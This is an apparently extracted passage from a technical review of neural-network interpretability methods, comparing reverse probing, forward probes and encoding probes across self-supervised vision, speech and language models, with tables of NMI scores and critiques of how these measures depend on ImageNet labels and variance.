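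Networks with higher linear accuracy generally have higher NMI too, but the two rankings differ near the top. SwAV and DINO tie for the best linear accuracy of any ResNet-50 in the comparison, but OBoW, whose linear accuracy is 1.5 points lower, has an NMI almost 3 points higher than either. PCL-v2's linear accuracy is nearly 8 points below DINO's, but its NMI is slightly higher.

One possible reason is that a forward probe can use directions in which the activations vary only slightly, while k-means mostly misses them, as it did with the hard feature in Lampinen's small network. DINO's ResNet-50 may keep more of its category information in such directions than PCL-v2 does, but Laina and colleagues did not test this.

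Longer training raised linear accuracy but didn't reliably make the clusters easier to describe, as measured by NMI. Between 200 and 800 epochs, SwAV's linear accuracy rose from 73.9 to 75.3 per cent while its NMI fell from 69.18 to 68.79. DeepCluster-v2 gained 0.9 points of linear accuracy between 400 and 800 epochs but lost 1.4 points of NMI. Both measures rose for the contrastive methods. Between 200 and 800 epochs, MoCo-v2's linear accuracy rose from 67.7 to 71.1 per cent and its NMI from 64.76 to 69.02.

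The vision transformers score far higher than the ResNet-50s. Switching MoCo-v3 from a ResNet-50 to a vision transformer raises its NMI by 7.6 points but its linear accuracy by only 2.1 points. The comparison between the two self-supervised transformers is less informative, because DINO was trained for many more epochs than MoCo-v3.

The supervised networks score highest in both architectures, but these scores are close to circular. The networks learned ImageNet's categories from the same photographs that Laina and colleagues later clustered. Those categories also make up 1,000 entries of the attribute vector, and K-means forms exactly 1,000 clusters. The supervised transformer's 94.36 is best read as an indication of how high the score goes when a network's clusters nearly match the labels.

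### Does the measure favour networks that cluster?

Laina and colleagues observed that networks which use clustering during training tend to score higher than others with similar linear accuracy. The cleanest comparison is between PCL-v2 and MoCo-v2, both trained for 200 epochs. Their linear accuracies are 67.6 and 67.7 per cent, but their NMIs are 68.89 and 64.76. SwAV is a partial exception, since it also uses clustering but scores no better than DINO.

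An obvious objection is that a measure based on clusters will favour networks trained to form clusters. Laina and colleagues reply that:

- MoCo-v3 and OBoW rank highest, and MoCo-v3 is contrastive, while OBoW predicts local patterns.
- The clustering used in training differs from the plain k-means used in the test. SeLa forces its clusters to be about equal in size, and DeepCluster-v2 uses a spherical version of k-means.
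- SeLa and DeepCluster-v2 trained with 3,000 clusters, so there is no reason to expect an advantage at K = 1,000.

OBoW is weak support for the paper's argument, because the paper elsewhere lists it among the methods that cluster during training. The remaining example, MoCo-v3, shows that a network can reach the top without clustering. Clustering could still give an advantage, and the gap between PCL-v2 and MoCo-v2 suggests that it gives a considerable one.

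This biases the score as a measure of how much a network has learned about human concepts, because a network with the same knowledge in a more diffuse form scores lower. The score is still a fair measure of whether those concepts organise the network's activations, even when training produced that organisation. Training that pulls activations into tight groups makes them easier for k-means to cluster, but tight groups of unrelated photographs would still score badly because no list of concepts would predict them.

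Laina and colleagues also fitted reverse probes to the clusters that SeLa itself had assigned during training. With 3,000 clusters in each case, SeLa's own clusters had an NMI of 62.02, compared with 64.66 for k-means clusters of the same network's activations. The researchers attribute the lower score to SeLa's rule that clusters must be equal in size. For SCAN, which refines its clusters in a separate stage after representation learning, the probe did better on the method's own clusters, predicting them with 62 per cent accuracy, compared with 54 per cent for the k-means clusters. So the score depends partly on how the activations are grouped, and a different clustering algorithm can change it by several points in either direction.

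### How much comes from ImageNet's own categories?

To find out which concepts matter, Laina and colleagues fitted probes with ImageNet's categories alone, then with the categories plus one group of concepts at a time. The table gives the NMI for the categories alone and the change from adding each group.

| Network | ImageNet categories only | + objects | + scenes | + materials | + textures | + other |
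|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v1 | 47.70 | +2.73 | +2.92 | +2.93 | +1.04 | +0.21 |
| MoCo-v2 | 57.39 | +2.43 | +2.09 | +2.03 | +0.43 | −0.24 |
| SwAV | 61.94 | +2.42 | +1.92 | +2.01 | +0.23 | −0.20 |
| SeLa-v2 | 63.29 | +2.23 | +1.69 | +1.69 | +0.03 | −0.45 |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 64.29 | +2.17 | +1.54 | +1.70 | +0.12 | −0.35 |
| OBoW | 64.73 | +2.77 | +1.82 | +2.13 | +0.11 | −0.15 |
| MoCo-v3 | 67.69 | +1.51 | +0.32 | +0.21 | −0.36 | −0.38 |

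Most of the score comes from ImageNet's categories, shown in the first column. MoCo-v3 scores 67.69 with these categories alone and 71.45 with all 2,343 concepts. These figures include a good deal of chance agreement. If the amount is about the same for both probes, the categories alone account for roughly 93 per cent of MoCo-v3's chance-corrected score and about 77 per cent of MoCo-v1's.

The score therefore largely measures agreement with ImageNet's labels. Linear accuracy measures agreement with the same labels, so the correlation between the two is unsurprising. Relying on these labels also limits what "interpretable" can mean here. ImageNet's 1,000 categories include over a hundred breeds of dog but no category for "person". If a network grouped photographs by what the people in them are doing, the groups might make sense to a human, but these categories would not help raise the network's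 score.

In the table, scenes and materials each add slightly more than objects do for MoCo-v1, but for MoCo-v3 they add almost nothing. In a separate comparison, object categories from Open Images and MS COCO gave the probe about as much information about MoCo-v1's clusters as ImageNet's categories did. ImageNet's categories are much finer, so MoCo-v1's clusters probably don't follow its more detailed distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog. Laina and colleagues conclude that better networks recover more of ImageNet's categories and rely less on lower-level properties such as texture. These results only describe how the final layer groups photographs, so a forward probe might still read textures from MoCo-v3 well.

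The gains also understate how strongly the additional concepts are related to the clusters, because the concepts overlap with the categories and a group's gain counts only the information that the categories don't already give the probe. A linear map from the experts' concepts to ImageNet's categories picks the right category for 46.8 per cent of photographs.

### Gains below zero

Seven of the 35 changes in the table are negative, the largest being −0.45 for SeLa-v2. True mutual information can't behave like this. If y stands for the ImageNet categories and z for an added group, then

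I(C; y, z) = I(C; y) + I(C; z | y),

and the last term is never negative, because learning something extra can't increase uncertainty on average. Nor does the restriction to linear maps explain the drop. A linear map can ignore the new concepts by giving them weights of zero, so the best achievable cross-entropy can't get worse either.

The negative values must come from the way the score is estimated. Fitting doesn't find the best possible weights, and each added concept adds 1,000 more. The published NMI also depends only on each photograph's most probable cluster, whereas fitting minimises the cross-entropy, and a lower cross-entropy doesn't guarantee a higher NMI. Differences between clusterings are a less likely cause, because the NMI varies little from one clustering to the next.

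An error of almost half a point makes several of the positive values doubtful as well. Texture gives a clear gain only for MoCo-v1, and MoCo-v3's gains from scenes and materials are too small to distinguish from zero. The error may also be partly one-sided. If adding a useless group lowers the NMI by 0.4 points, a measured gain of 0.3 could mean a true gain of 0.7. MoCo-v3's row shows some sign of this, since the five changes add up to only 1.30, while all the groups together raise the NMI by 3.76. Concepts that are informative only in combination could also produce such a gap, and we can't separate the two explanations using the published numbers.

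The "other" group may have had little chance to contribute. Laina and colleagues call the sentiment labels somewhat unreliable, and the style labels may hardly have varied. To assign a style, they used CLIP to compare each photograph with eight sentences, such as "macro photography", and chose the most similar one if its similarity was at least 0.5. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) used a CLIP model to compare written descriptions with crops of photographs, and the average similarities ranged from 0.13 to 0.35. If the threshold of 0.5 applied to the same scale, nearly every photograph would have received no style label.

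### Clusters that share a category

Laina and colleagues found more pairs of clusters that, like the two clusters of French horns, a probe confuses until it is given concepts beyond ImageNet's categories. Adding objects as concepts let the probe separate several of these pairs by "person" and related concepts such as "human hand". One pair is two clusters labelled "hockey puck" that look nothing like each other, which the probe could tell apart by "person" and "sports equipment". Laina and colleagues suggest that people would probably also separate these photographs, in which case the network's clusters are closer to human intuition than ImageNet's category is.

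Scene concepts separated volcanoes from mountains with creeks, birds in flight from perched birds, and the insides of buildings from the outsides. Material concepts helped distinguish a cluster of shipwrecks. Textures distinguished cut fruit from whole fruit and peacocks with open plumage from those with closed plumage, although the clusters in these pairs were usually lower quality.

These pairs are evidence that self-supervised networks group photographs partly by context and by combinations of concepts, even though ImageNet's photographs are of objects. They don't show how common such groupings are, because Laina and colleagues selected the pairs for the size of the improvement. The modest gains of about 2 points from objects, scenes and materials are a better guide. The concept that separates a pair may also stand in for another difference between the photographs. Photographs of people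 playing French horns probably differ in background, lighting and the size of the instrument from photographs of the horns alone, and the probe can only use the concepts on its list.

### Can people see what the clusters have in common?

A list of concepts can miss a grouping that people would recognise at once. Before developing the reverse probe, Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, tested whether people could recognise clusters without such a list. They showed each participant ten photographs from a cluster and two new ones, one from the same cluster and one from outside it, and asked which fitted better. A cluster's learnability is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50 per cent. To measure describability, they replaced the ten photographs with a short written description.

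The clusters came from SeLa and MoCo-v1, with K = 3,000. The experimenters sorted them by purity, which measures how far a cluster agrees with ImageNet's categories:

purity = 1 − H / log K,

where H is the entropy of the categories within the cluster. Purity is 1 if all the photographs belong to one category. The scale is quite forgiving, since a cluster split evenly between two categories still has a purity of about 0.9. At 0.5, a cluster is as mixed as if it held several dozen categories in equal shares.

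The experimenters took ten clusters from each purity range and collected 600 answers per range. For purities between 0.5 and 0.6, participants chose correctly 97.2 per cent of the time for SeLa and 96.5 per cent for MoCo-v1, close to their 99 per cent on ImageNet's own categories. Accuracy fell noticeably only for the least pure clusters, between 0.3 and 0.4, to 71.8 per cent for SeLa and 89.8 per cent for MoCo-v1. People can therefore readily learn clusters that mix dozens of ImageNet categories, which is good evidence that a score based mainly on those categories underestimates how much sense the clusters make. MoCo-v1 has one of the lower NMIs in the reverse-probing results, yet participants learned most of its clusters easily.

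Descriptions worked nearly as well as examples. With descriptions written by people, participants were right at least 94 per cent of the time for every purity range above 0.4. For SeLa's least pure clusters, participants did better with a description (84.2 per cent) than with ten photographs (71.8 per cent). Some of these clusters consist of blurry or grainy photographs, and "low quality photo" conveys what they share more clearly than examples do, because people looking at the examples naturally focus on their subjects.

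People did much worse when the wrong photograph came from the most similar other cluster instead of a random one, with accuracy between 55 and 75 per cent across all purity ranges. Laina and colleagues attribute this to the large number of clusters, three for every ImageNet category, which probably splits natural groups. People could evidently tell what a cluster was about but often could not distinguish it from a similar one. A reverse probe has to make these harder distinctions too, because it must pick the right cluster out of all of them, including close neighbours. That is one reason its accuracy can stay below 60 per cent for networks whose clusters look sensible.

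The same study also compared the two networks' clusters with each other. On a chance-corrected scale from 0 to 100, SeLa's clusters agreed with ImageNet's categories at 40.7 and MoCo-v1's at 37.3. The two networks' clusters agreed more with each other, at 44.0, even though the networks were trained by quite different methods. Participants presumably picked up on some of this shared structure in the clusters of middling purity.

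### A human test of newer networks

In 2026, Colin and colleagues ran a different kind of human test on six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B are supervised, DINOv2 and DINOv3 are self-supervised successors of DINO, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text.

The test concerns features, which are directions in activation space, rather than clusters. For each network, the experimenters trained a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that approximates every activation vector as a combination of at most 38 directions from a list of 7,680 (3,840 for ViT-S). For each of 559 ImageNet photographs, they then selected the three features that mattered most for classifying it.

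Participants saw a synthetic image that strongly activates a feature and nine photographs with heatmaps showing where the feature is active. They then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new photograph. On a scale where chance is 50 and the maximum is 100, ViT-B scored 86. ViT-S, CLIP and DINOv3 were close to 80, and SigLIP and DINOv2 scored about 71. In a second task, participants described features in their own words, and descriptions of the same feature agreed most for ViT-B and least for DINOv2. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

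In an earlier report on the clicking task, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) conclude that self-supervised and foundation models are consistently less interpretable than supervised ones. That holds in comparison with ViT-B, which is the same size as the other four models, but the smaller ViT-S does no better at the task than CLIP or DINOv3.

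Both the 2026 test and reverse probing rank supervised networks first. The reverse probing result was suspect because the supervised networks had learned the labels used in that test. Participants in the 2026 test had no list of labels, so its result is more independent. But it still depends partly on ImageNet, because the experimenters chose features by their importance for classifying ImageNet photographs, which may favour networks trained to recognise categories.

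The two methods disagree about how interpretability relates to accuracy. Reverse-probing scores rise with linear accuracy, whereas Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between ImageNet accuracy and success at the clicking task (ρ = −0.48, p = 0.33). DINOv2 classifies ImageNet photographs with 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 78.9 per cent for ViT-B, yet it came last in the task, even though participants were more confident about its features than about any other network's. Interpretability did correlate with how narrowly a feature's activity was confined to part of the image (ρ = 0.91), and with how well the network's measure of similarity matched people's on broad distinctions, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass (ρ = 0.84). With only six networks, all of these correlations are fragile. The disagreement is not very surprising, though, because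 a reverse-probing score that comes mostly from ImageNet's categories should rise with ImageNet accuracy whether or not people can make sense of the network.

Colin and colleagues also criticize two-way choices like those in the 2020 test. In an established version of the task, participants see examples that activate a feature strongly and examples that activate it weakly, then pick the better match from two new photographs. When the experimenters replaced the strong examples with uninformative ones, participants still chose correctly 60 per cent of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer, apparently by ruling out what the feature was not about. The 2020 test showed no counterexamples in advance, so participants could not use this shortcut in the same form. Still, they only had to judge which of two photographs looked more like the other ten, which they could often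 do without being able to say what the ten had in common. The high scores for written descriptions are better evidence that people could put the shared property into words.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a reverse probe of DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP or SigLIP. DINOv2 would be the most interesting case, because its high ImageNet accuracy suggests it would score high, and a high score would conflict with the results from human participants for the same network.

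## What changes when concepts predict activations instead of the other way round?

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, forward probes are among the most widely used tools for analysing neural networks. Mutual information is symmetric, so a photograph's cluster gives exactly as much information about its concepts as the concepts give about the cluster. For this reason, reversing the probes might seem pointless.

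Direction matters because researchers fit a linear map instead of computing this quantity exactly, and the limits of a linear map depend on which variables it takes as input. Usable information is therefore asymmetric, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes.

### Four clusters in a plane

The earlier example of four clusters at the corners of a square comes from Laina and colleagues' comparison of two imaginary networks. Both networks represent each picture by two activations, as a point in a plane, and both form one tight cluster for each combination of colour and shape.

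Suppose that in the first network the red clusters lie above the blue ones, and the squares lie to the left of the circles. One straight line separates the colours and another separates the shapes, so forward probes for both properties are 100 per cent accurate. In the second network, from the earlier example, the two circle clusters are swapped, so the red clusters are at opposite corners. The probe for shape is still 100 per cent accurate, but the probe for colour drops to 50 per cent.

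A straight line can do better than that. If the clusters are equal in size, a line that separates the blue circles in the top right corner from everything else, and labels everything else red, is right for three clusters out of four, or 75 per cent. Logistic regression, the usual fitting method, doesn't find this line because it minimises cross-entropy, not the number of mistakes. If the corners are at ±1 on each axis and the score is x + y − 1, where a positive score means blue, the blue circles get a score of 1, both red clusters get −1, and the blue squares get −3. The loss is 0.45 bits for each of the three correct clusters but 4.4 bits for the blue squares, which are confidently misclassified, so the average is 1.44 bits. Setting the weights to zero gives an average loss of only 1 bit, and no line gives a lower one.

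The reverse probe takes colour and shape as input and identifies all four clusters in both networks. Laina and colleagues say that the second network has discovered the concept of a red square without identifying "red" in isolation.

The reverse probe gives both networks the same score because a cluster index is only a label, and swapping the positions of two clusters doesn't change which pictures belong together. This is an advantage if you want to know whether the network's groups make sense to people, but a drawback if you want to know what a later layer could easily read. A linear readout can extract colour from the first network but not from the second, and only the forward probe detects this difference.

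The reverse probe failed earlier on two clusters that each mixed colours and shapes crosswise, for the same reason that the forward probe fails here. A linear map can't capture a crosswise pattern in its input, whether the input consists of activations or concepts.

### Encoding models in neuroscience

Neuroscientists were fitting models in both directions long before anyone probed an artificial network. They call predicting features from brain activity decoding, and predicting brain activity from features encoding. In *Probing artificial neural networks*, Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) explain that a decoder tests whether activity predicts a feature and ignores all other variation in the activity, while an encoder measures how much of the total variation in activity a set of features explains.

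Encoders are useful for comparing sets of features. Wehbe and colleagues compared how well syntactic, semantic and discourse-level features of a text predict brain activity during language comprehension. Ivanova and colleagues argue that if two sets of features are equally easy to decode but one explains more of the variance, that set is probably closer to what the system represents. For example, if phonetic features predict a brain region's activity better than syntactic features do, the region is more like a phonetic processor than a syntactic one. They recommend a decoder for testing whether later processing could easily extract a feature, because a decoder imitates that extraction.

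They also warn that a richer set of features will usually fit better, whatever the system does. A list of every letter in every word of a sentence would almost certainly predict activity better than a list of syntactic labels, but would give little insight into the system.

### An encoding probe for speech and text models

In *Beyond Decodability* (May 2026), Shen, Bentum and colleagues applied this approach to wav2vec2, a speech model, and BERT, a text model. Wav2vec2 has 12 layers with 768 activations each and learned from 960 hours of audiobook recordings without transcripts. The researchers tested this base model, a version tuned to transcribe speech, and a version they had tuned themselves to recognise speakers.

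Their encoding probe predicts the activation vector itself, without quantisation. In wav2vec2 the vector belongs to a frame, a slice of sound about 25 milliseconds long, and in BERT it belongs to a word or part of a word. The researchers sampled about 230,000 frames and 180,000 pieces of text from 100 hours of recordings and their transcripts, and described each one with these features:

| Feature set | Contents |
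|---|---|
| Acoustics | 25 measurements of the sound, such as loudness and pitch |
| Phonetics | The probability of each phone (speech sound), estimated by software |
| Speaker | One entry per speaker, set to 1 for the person talking |
| Syntax | Part of speech, grammatical relation, depth in the sentence's syntax tree, position in the sentence, sentence length |
| Lexicon | 100 numbers for the word from fastText, a collection of word vectors that ignore context |

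BERT's probe naturally uses only syntax and lexicon. Each activation aⱼ is predicted by a weighted sum of the features y₁, y₂ and so on:

âⱼ = bⱼ + Wⱼ₁y₁ + Wⱼ₂y₂ + …

Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. The researchers set the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, which means trying different values on parts of the fitting data. They then computed the unexplained variance on a held-out fifth of the data:

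UV = sum of (a − â)² / sum of (a − mean of a)² = 1 − R²

A UV of 0 means perfect prediction, and a UV of 1 means the features do no better than always predicting the average activation.

To measure what one set of features contributes, Shen and colleagues remove it, fit the regression again and look at how much the UV rises:

contribution of S = UV(all features except S) − UV(all features)

Refitting the model without a feature set lets the remaining features account for any information they share with it, so the rise in error measures only what they can't account for. But if two sets carry the same information, removing either one alone doesn't raise the error, so Shen and colleagues also remove sets in pairs.

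Forward probes can control for overlapping features too. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures how much usable information a representation provides about a property beyond a baseline, such as the identity of the word. The encoding probe can control for several properties at once and measures their contributions on one scale, as shares of the same variance.

### Speakers are easy to decode but explain little

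In the base model, a forward probe identified speakers best at layer 12, with 94.5 per cent accuracy, and phones best at layer 9, with 70.3 per cent. These are balanced accuracies, which weight every speaker or phone equally, however often it occurs. The two figures can't be used to compare how strongly the model represents speakers and phones, because the speaker task has about 250 possible answers and the phone task a few dozen, and some distinctions are harder than others.

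The encoding probe reversed the order of importance. Removing the phonetic features raised the unexplained variance more than removing the speaker labels did, and acoustics also contributed more than speaker identity, at every layer.

A concept can be easy to decode from activations yet explain little of their variance. Suppose a network has two units, and that speaker and phone vary independently. The first unit outputs 0.1 for one speaker and −0.1 for the other, with no noise. The second outputs 1 for one phone and −1 for the other, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A forward probe identifies the speaker every time but gets the phone right only 84 per cent of the time. The variance is 0.01 in the first unit and 2 in the second, half of which comes from the phone, so the speaker explains 0.5 per cent of the total variance and the phone explains 50 per cent. The results differ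 because decoding accuracy depends on the size of a concept's effect relative to the noise that obscures it, while explained variance depends on its size relative to all the variation in the activations.

The tuned models show the gap most clearly. In layers 9 to 12 of the speaker-tuned model, the full set of features explained most of the variance, but without the speaker labels the UV was close to 1. Removing acoustics or phonetics made hardly any difference from about layer 7 onwards, yet a forward probe could still decode phones from the top layers with well above baseline accuracy. In the top layers of the model tuned for transcription, a forward probe could still identify speakers better than chance, but speaker identity explained very little of the variance.

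Shen and colleagues conclude that the top layers of the speaker-tuned model encode speaker identity almost exclusively. This describes the variance accurately, but the forward probe shows that phonetic information is still there. The result also depends on the data, because the researchers tuned the model on the same 100-hour collection that they used for the probe. The probe's speaker labels were therefore the ones the model had learned to produce. The supervised networks had the same advantage in reverse probing. A public version of wav2vec2, tuned to recognise speakers in a different collection, looked much like the base model. Shen and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar data or a difference in the tuning may explain this.

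A richer set of features is probably not why phonetics contributed more than speaker identity in the base model. Two differences should have favoured speaker identity. Its labels take up about 250 entries, far more than the phonetic features do. Phonetics also overlaps with acoustics, so acoustic features can take over part of its contribution when phonetics is missing. Speaker identity has no such substitute, since a linear classifier could identify the speaker from a frame's acoustic and phonetic features only 7 per cent of the time.

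### Does syntax add anything to words?

Part of speech is easy to decode from language models, but a probe may only be detecting which word it is, since many words almost always have the same part of speech. Shen and colleagues tested this by removing the syntactic features while keeping the lexical ones. The UV rose in BERT, the base speech model and the transcription-tuned one, so syntax explained some variance that the word vectors didn't. Removing the lexical features raised the UV more in all three models. Both effects were larger in BERT than in the speech models. Tuning for transcription also increased both effects, even though it made the activations somewhat harder to predict overall.

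Shen and colleagues take this as evidence that word identity doesn't account for all of the decodable syntax. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the lexical features are only a proxy for word identity. A linear classifier predicted part of speech from the fastText vectors with only 62.8 per cent accuracy, and the word itself should allow a much better guess. Adding part of speech to the regression may therefore supply information about the word that the vectors lack or that a linear map can't extract from them. The syntactic features also include the word's position in the sentence, and BERT adds a position vector to every token, so some of the contribution of "syntax" in BERT may come from position rather than grammar. Splitting the syntactic features and removing them one at a time would help to settle both questions.

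The lexicon's higher ranking is doubtful for a different reason. When the researchers compressed the 100 lexical numbers for each word to 25 in the base speech model, the lexicon's contribution fell to about 57 per cent of its original value. With 10 numbers, it fell to about 29 per cent. So a good part of the lexicon's lead may simply reflect how many numbers describe each word, as Ivanova and colleagues warned.

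In another check, Shen and colleagues shuffled a set of features between frames instead of removing it, which keeps the number of inputs the same but destroys the information. The results hardly changed, so the number of inputs alone does not explain them. A set with more informative numbers still has an advantage, so they put more trust in comparisons of the same features across models, such as the finding that phonetics contributes more in the upper layers after tuning for transcription.

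The paper lists other limitations. Ridge regression may miss nonlinear relationships, and features that weren't included can't receive credit. Working frame by frame may under-represent structure that extends over a whole sentence, and audiobook narrators don't speak as people do in conversation or in a noisy room. The probe is also purely observational, so it can't establish what role a feature plays in the model's computations.

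### Predicting an index or the whole vector

The encoding probe and the reverse probe both run from concepts to activations, but they predict different things. Laina and colleagues considered predicting the activation vector directly. They decided against average squared error as a score because it depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying every activation by 10 makes the error 100 times larger, although nothing of interest has changed. The fraction of variance left unexplained stays the same, because the total variance grows by the same factor as the error.

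Another advantage of quantisation is that it makes the target a discrete variable whose entropy researchers can calculate, so the score can be expressed in bits and has a known maximum. The R² of a regression instead measures shares of variance, and a network may have plenty of variance that doesn't distinguish anything.

The other advantage is that the positions of the clusters no longer matter. In the plane example, suppose an encoding probe uses colour and shape to predict the two coordinates of a picture. In the first network, it predicts both perfectly. In the second, shape still gives the horizontal coordinate, but the vertical one is high for red squares and blue circles and low for the other two clusters. Linear regression can't predict the vertical coordinate from colour and shape, so the UV is 0.5. A reverse probe gives each cluster its own weights and identifies all four. An encoding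 probe could match this with an extra feature for "red and square", but someone would have to think of adding it.

Quantisation discards everything that varies within a cluster. In the top layers of the speaker-tuned model, for example, k-means with one cluster per speaker would presumably group the frames by speaker, and the cluster index would then contain almost no information about phones. An encoding probe with enough data would still detect even a small phonetic contribution.

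A larger K recovers some of the lost detail. Laina and colleagues found that the estimated mutual information rises steadily with K. In the limit, each cluster would hold a single photograph and there would be no shared features to learn from, so K can't grow very far in practice. Their comparison of K values from 500 to 3,000 suggests that the lost detail differs between networks. The ranking stayed mostly the same, but BYOL caught up with the best networks as K grew, and PCL-v2 fell behind.

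### Concepts that take up little variance

Both methods tend to miss concepts that change the activations only slightly. For the encoding probe this follows from the definition of the score. Suppose a concept is present in a share p of the inputs and shifts the activation vector by d whenever it is present. If it varies independently of everything else, it contributes

p(1 − p) × (length of d)²

to the variance. A shift half as long contributes a quarter as much. Rare concepts also lose out, since one that is present in 1 per cent of inputs contributes about 25 times less than an equally large shift that is present in half of them.

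K-means also divides the inputs along directions in which the activations vary a lot. It is designed to minimize the variance within clusters, which is the same as maximizing the variance between them, because the two add up to the total variance. In the example with two units, two clusters would separate the inputs by the second unit, and the cluster index would contain no information about the speaker. The reverse probe can't recover information that the clusters leave out, however good the list of concepts is.

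Laina and colleagues standardise the units before clustering, and doing so changes the result in this example. Once both units have a variance of 1, the speaker explains 50 per cent of the total variance and the phone only 25 per cent, and K-means with two clusters now groups the inputs by speaker. Rescaling a unit doesn't change what a network can compute, since the next layer's weights can undo it. Shares of explained variance are therefore partly a matter of convention, and which of two concepts explains more can depend on whether the researcher standardised the units.

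Standardising recovers the speaker's signal here only because one unit encodes the speaker and nothing else. In the small network that Lampinen and colleagues describe, even the units that carried information about the hard feature varied mostly with the easy one. Dividing such a unit's activation by its standard deviation scales both signals by the same factor, so the easy feature still dominates.

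The variance figures given earlier for that network come from regressing the activations on each feature, which is an encoding probe. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* reports that keeping only the two directions with the most variance left the network's accuracy on the easy feature perfect but reduced its accuracy on the hard feature to chance. Accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until at least four directions were kept.

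Some of the causes have little to do with how the network uses a feature. Features that the network learned first accounted for more variance, and training it on the hard feature first narrowed the gap between easy and hard features. Features present in 10 per cent of the training examples accounted for less variance than equally difficult features present in half. In transformers trained to report several features in sequence, features reported earlier generally accounted for more variance too.

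The gap can also arise because a network can compute a nonlinear feature through different intermediate steps, and its activations may follow these steps more closely than the final result. To cover every possible set of steps, the experimenters also ran the regression with a separate label for each pattern of the inputs that determine the hard feature. This closed the gap when the network had learned the hard feature first, but not when it had learned both features together. For most real concepts, nobody knows the possible intermediate steps, so nobody can add them to a list of concepts.

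The bias doesn't always favour simple features over complex ones, which makes it harder for researchers to allow for. In ordinary convolutional networks trained to recognise an object's colour, texture and shape, colour accounted for the most variance and was the easiest to learn. In ResNets trained on the same task, shape accounted for the most variance even though it was the hardest to learn, but this changed when the images contained several objects and the task had fewer categories. Most of the networks in the reverse-probing comparison are ResNet-50s, so we can't tell in advance which concepts their clusters under-represent.

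Ignoring variance altogether isn't a solution either, because many directions in a network's activations are just noise, as Lampinen and colleagues point out. In their small network, all but two directions in the layer before the output must be irrelevant to the network's answers, and a method that counted every direction equally would mostly measure the irrelevant ones. A forward probe can pick out a direction with little variance, but it needs labels for the concept, so someone must already suspect the concept is there.

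## What other discrete codes have been matched with concepts?

Researchers have matched cluster indices and similar codes with concepts in speech models, language models, medical imaging and image generators. Few fitted a linear map from concepts to codes. Most counted how often a code coincided with a label, or asked people or a language model to name a cluster after seeing its contents.

### Units of speech

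*HuBERT* (2021) introduced a speech network of the same name that learns from recordings without transcripts. It is trained to predict the k-means cluster of each masked frame of sound. The first clusters group frames by simple acoustic measurements, and later ones by the activations of an earlier version of the network. Such clusters are now called discrete speech units.

To check whether the units follow speech sounds, the HuBERT researchers compared each frame's unit z with its phone label y. They used three scores:

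phone purity = sum over units of p(z) × (the largest p(y | z))

cluster purity = sum over phones of p(y) × (the largest p(z | y))

PNMI = I(y; z) / H(y) = 1 − H(y | z) / H(y)

Phone purity is the share of frames whose phone is the most common one in their unit. Cluster purity is the share of frames whose unit is the most common one for their phone. PNMI, or phone-normalised mutual information, is the share of the uncertainty about a frame's phone that knowing its unit removes.

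Suppose some recordings contain two phones, "s" and "a", and two speakers, with all four combinations equally common. A network has one unit for each combination. The unit determines the phone, so phone purity and PNMI are both 1, but cluster purity is only 0.5 because each phone's frames are split between two units. A reverse probe with only phone labels would recover 1 of the 2 bits in the unit index, and would need speaker labels to recover the other. PNMI divides by the entropy of the phones, so it isn't lowered when units also encode the speaker. Splitting a unit in two can't lower PNMI, even if the split is random, so PNMI scores are only comparable between codebooks of the same size.

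Chance agreement matters much less here than in reverse probing because there are only a few dozen phones. A table of 250 units by 40 phones has 10,000 cells, and an hour of speech provides about 180,000 frames to fill them.

Labrak et al. (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling*, took 250 units from WavLM, a successor to HuBERT. They used software to mark where each phoneme starts and ends in a recording, then measured how much of each unit's time falls within each phoneme. With phonemes as rows and units as columns, the results form a clear diagonal, which indicates that many units specialise in one phoneme. The plot slightly overstates the match, though, because units have no natural order. The diagonal presumably comes from sorting the columns, which would produce a faint diagonal even from noise. A PNMI score would have been more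 informative.

With 250 units for about 40 phonemes, the units can also encode other information. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) finds that a frame's activations also encode the neighbouring phones. One unit might therefore stand for "a" after "s" and another for "a" after "m", which would lower cluster purity but not PNMI. The paper suggests that this context is why such units work better for speech recognition than the tokens of audio codecs, which learn codes for compressing and reproducing sound. It leaves this hypothesis to future work.

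Quantisation can also discard information that listeners need. In Mandarin, the syllable "ma" can mean mother, hemp, horse or scold, depending on its tone, so units that capture only the consonant and the vowel cannot distinguish these four words. *Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize* (2026) probes speech units for tone in Mandarin and Yorùbá and finds that tone is hard to quantise. One plausible reason is that tone changes the activations less than consonants and vowels do.

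Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens*, artificially alter the prosody of recordings (features such as pitch and rhythm) and measure how sensitive the units are to the change. This approach doesn't need a label for every frame, because the experimenters know what they changed. But a unit may also react to side effects of the audio processing, so a good test needs a control that processes the sound without changing its prosody. Onda and colleagues point out that developers usually choose the number of clusters by rule of thumb, before they train the language model that will use the units.

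### Clusters of words

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022), Dalvi and colleagues treat clusters of word activations as candidate concepts. Each occurrence of a word has its own vector, so "bank" can belong to several clusters. Their algorithm starts with every vector as a separate cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variance within clusters, until K remain. Human annotators then look for a relation of any kind between the words in each cluster. For example, the words may all be names of ice-hockey teams, begin with "anti", or be first-person singular verbs. If the annotators find no relation, they label the cluster uninterpretable, although Dalvi and colleagues concede that BERT may have learned a relation that people can't see.

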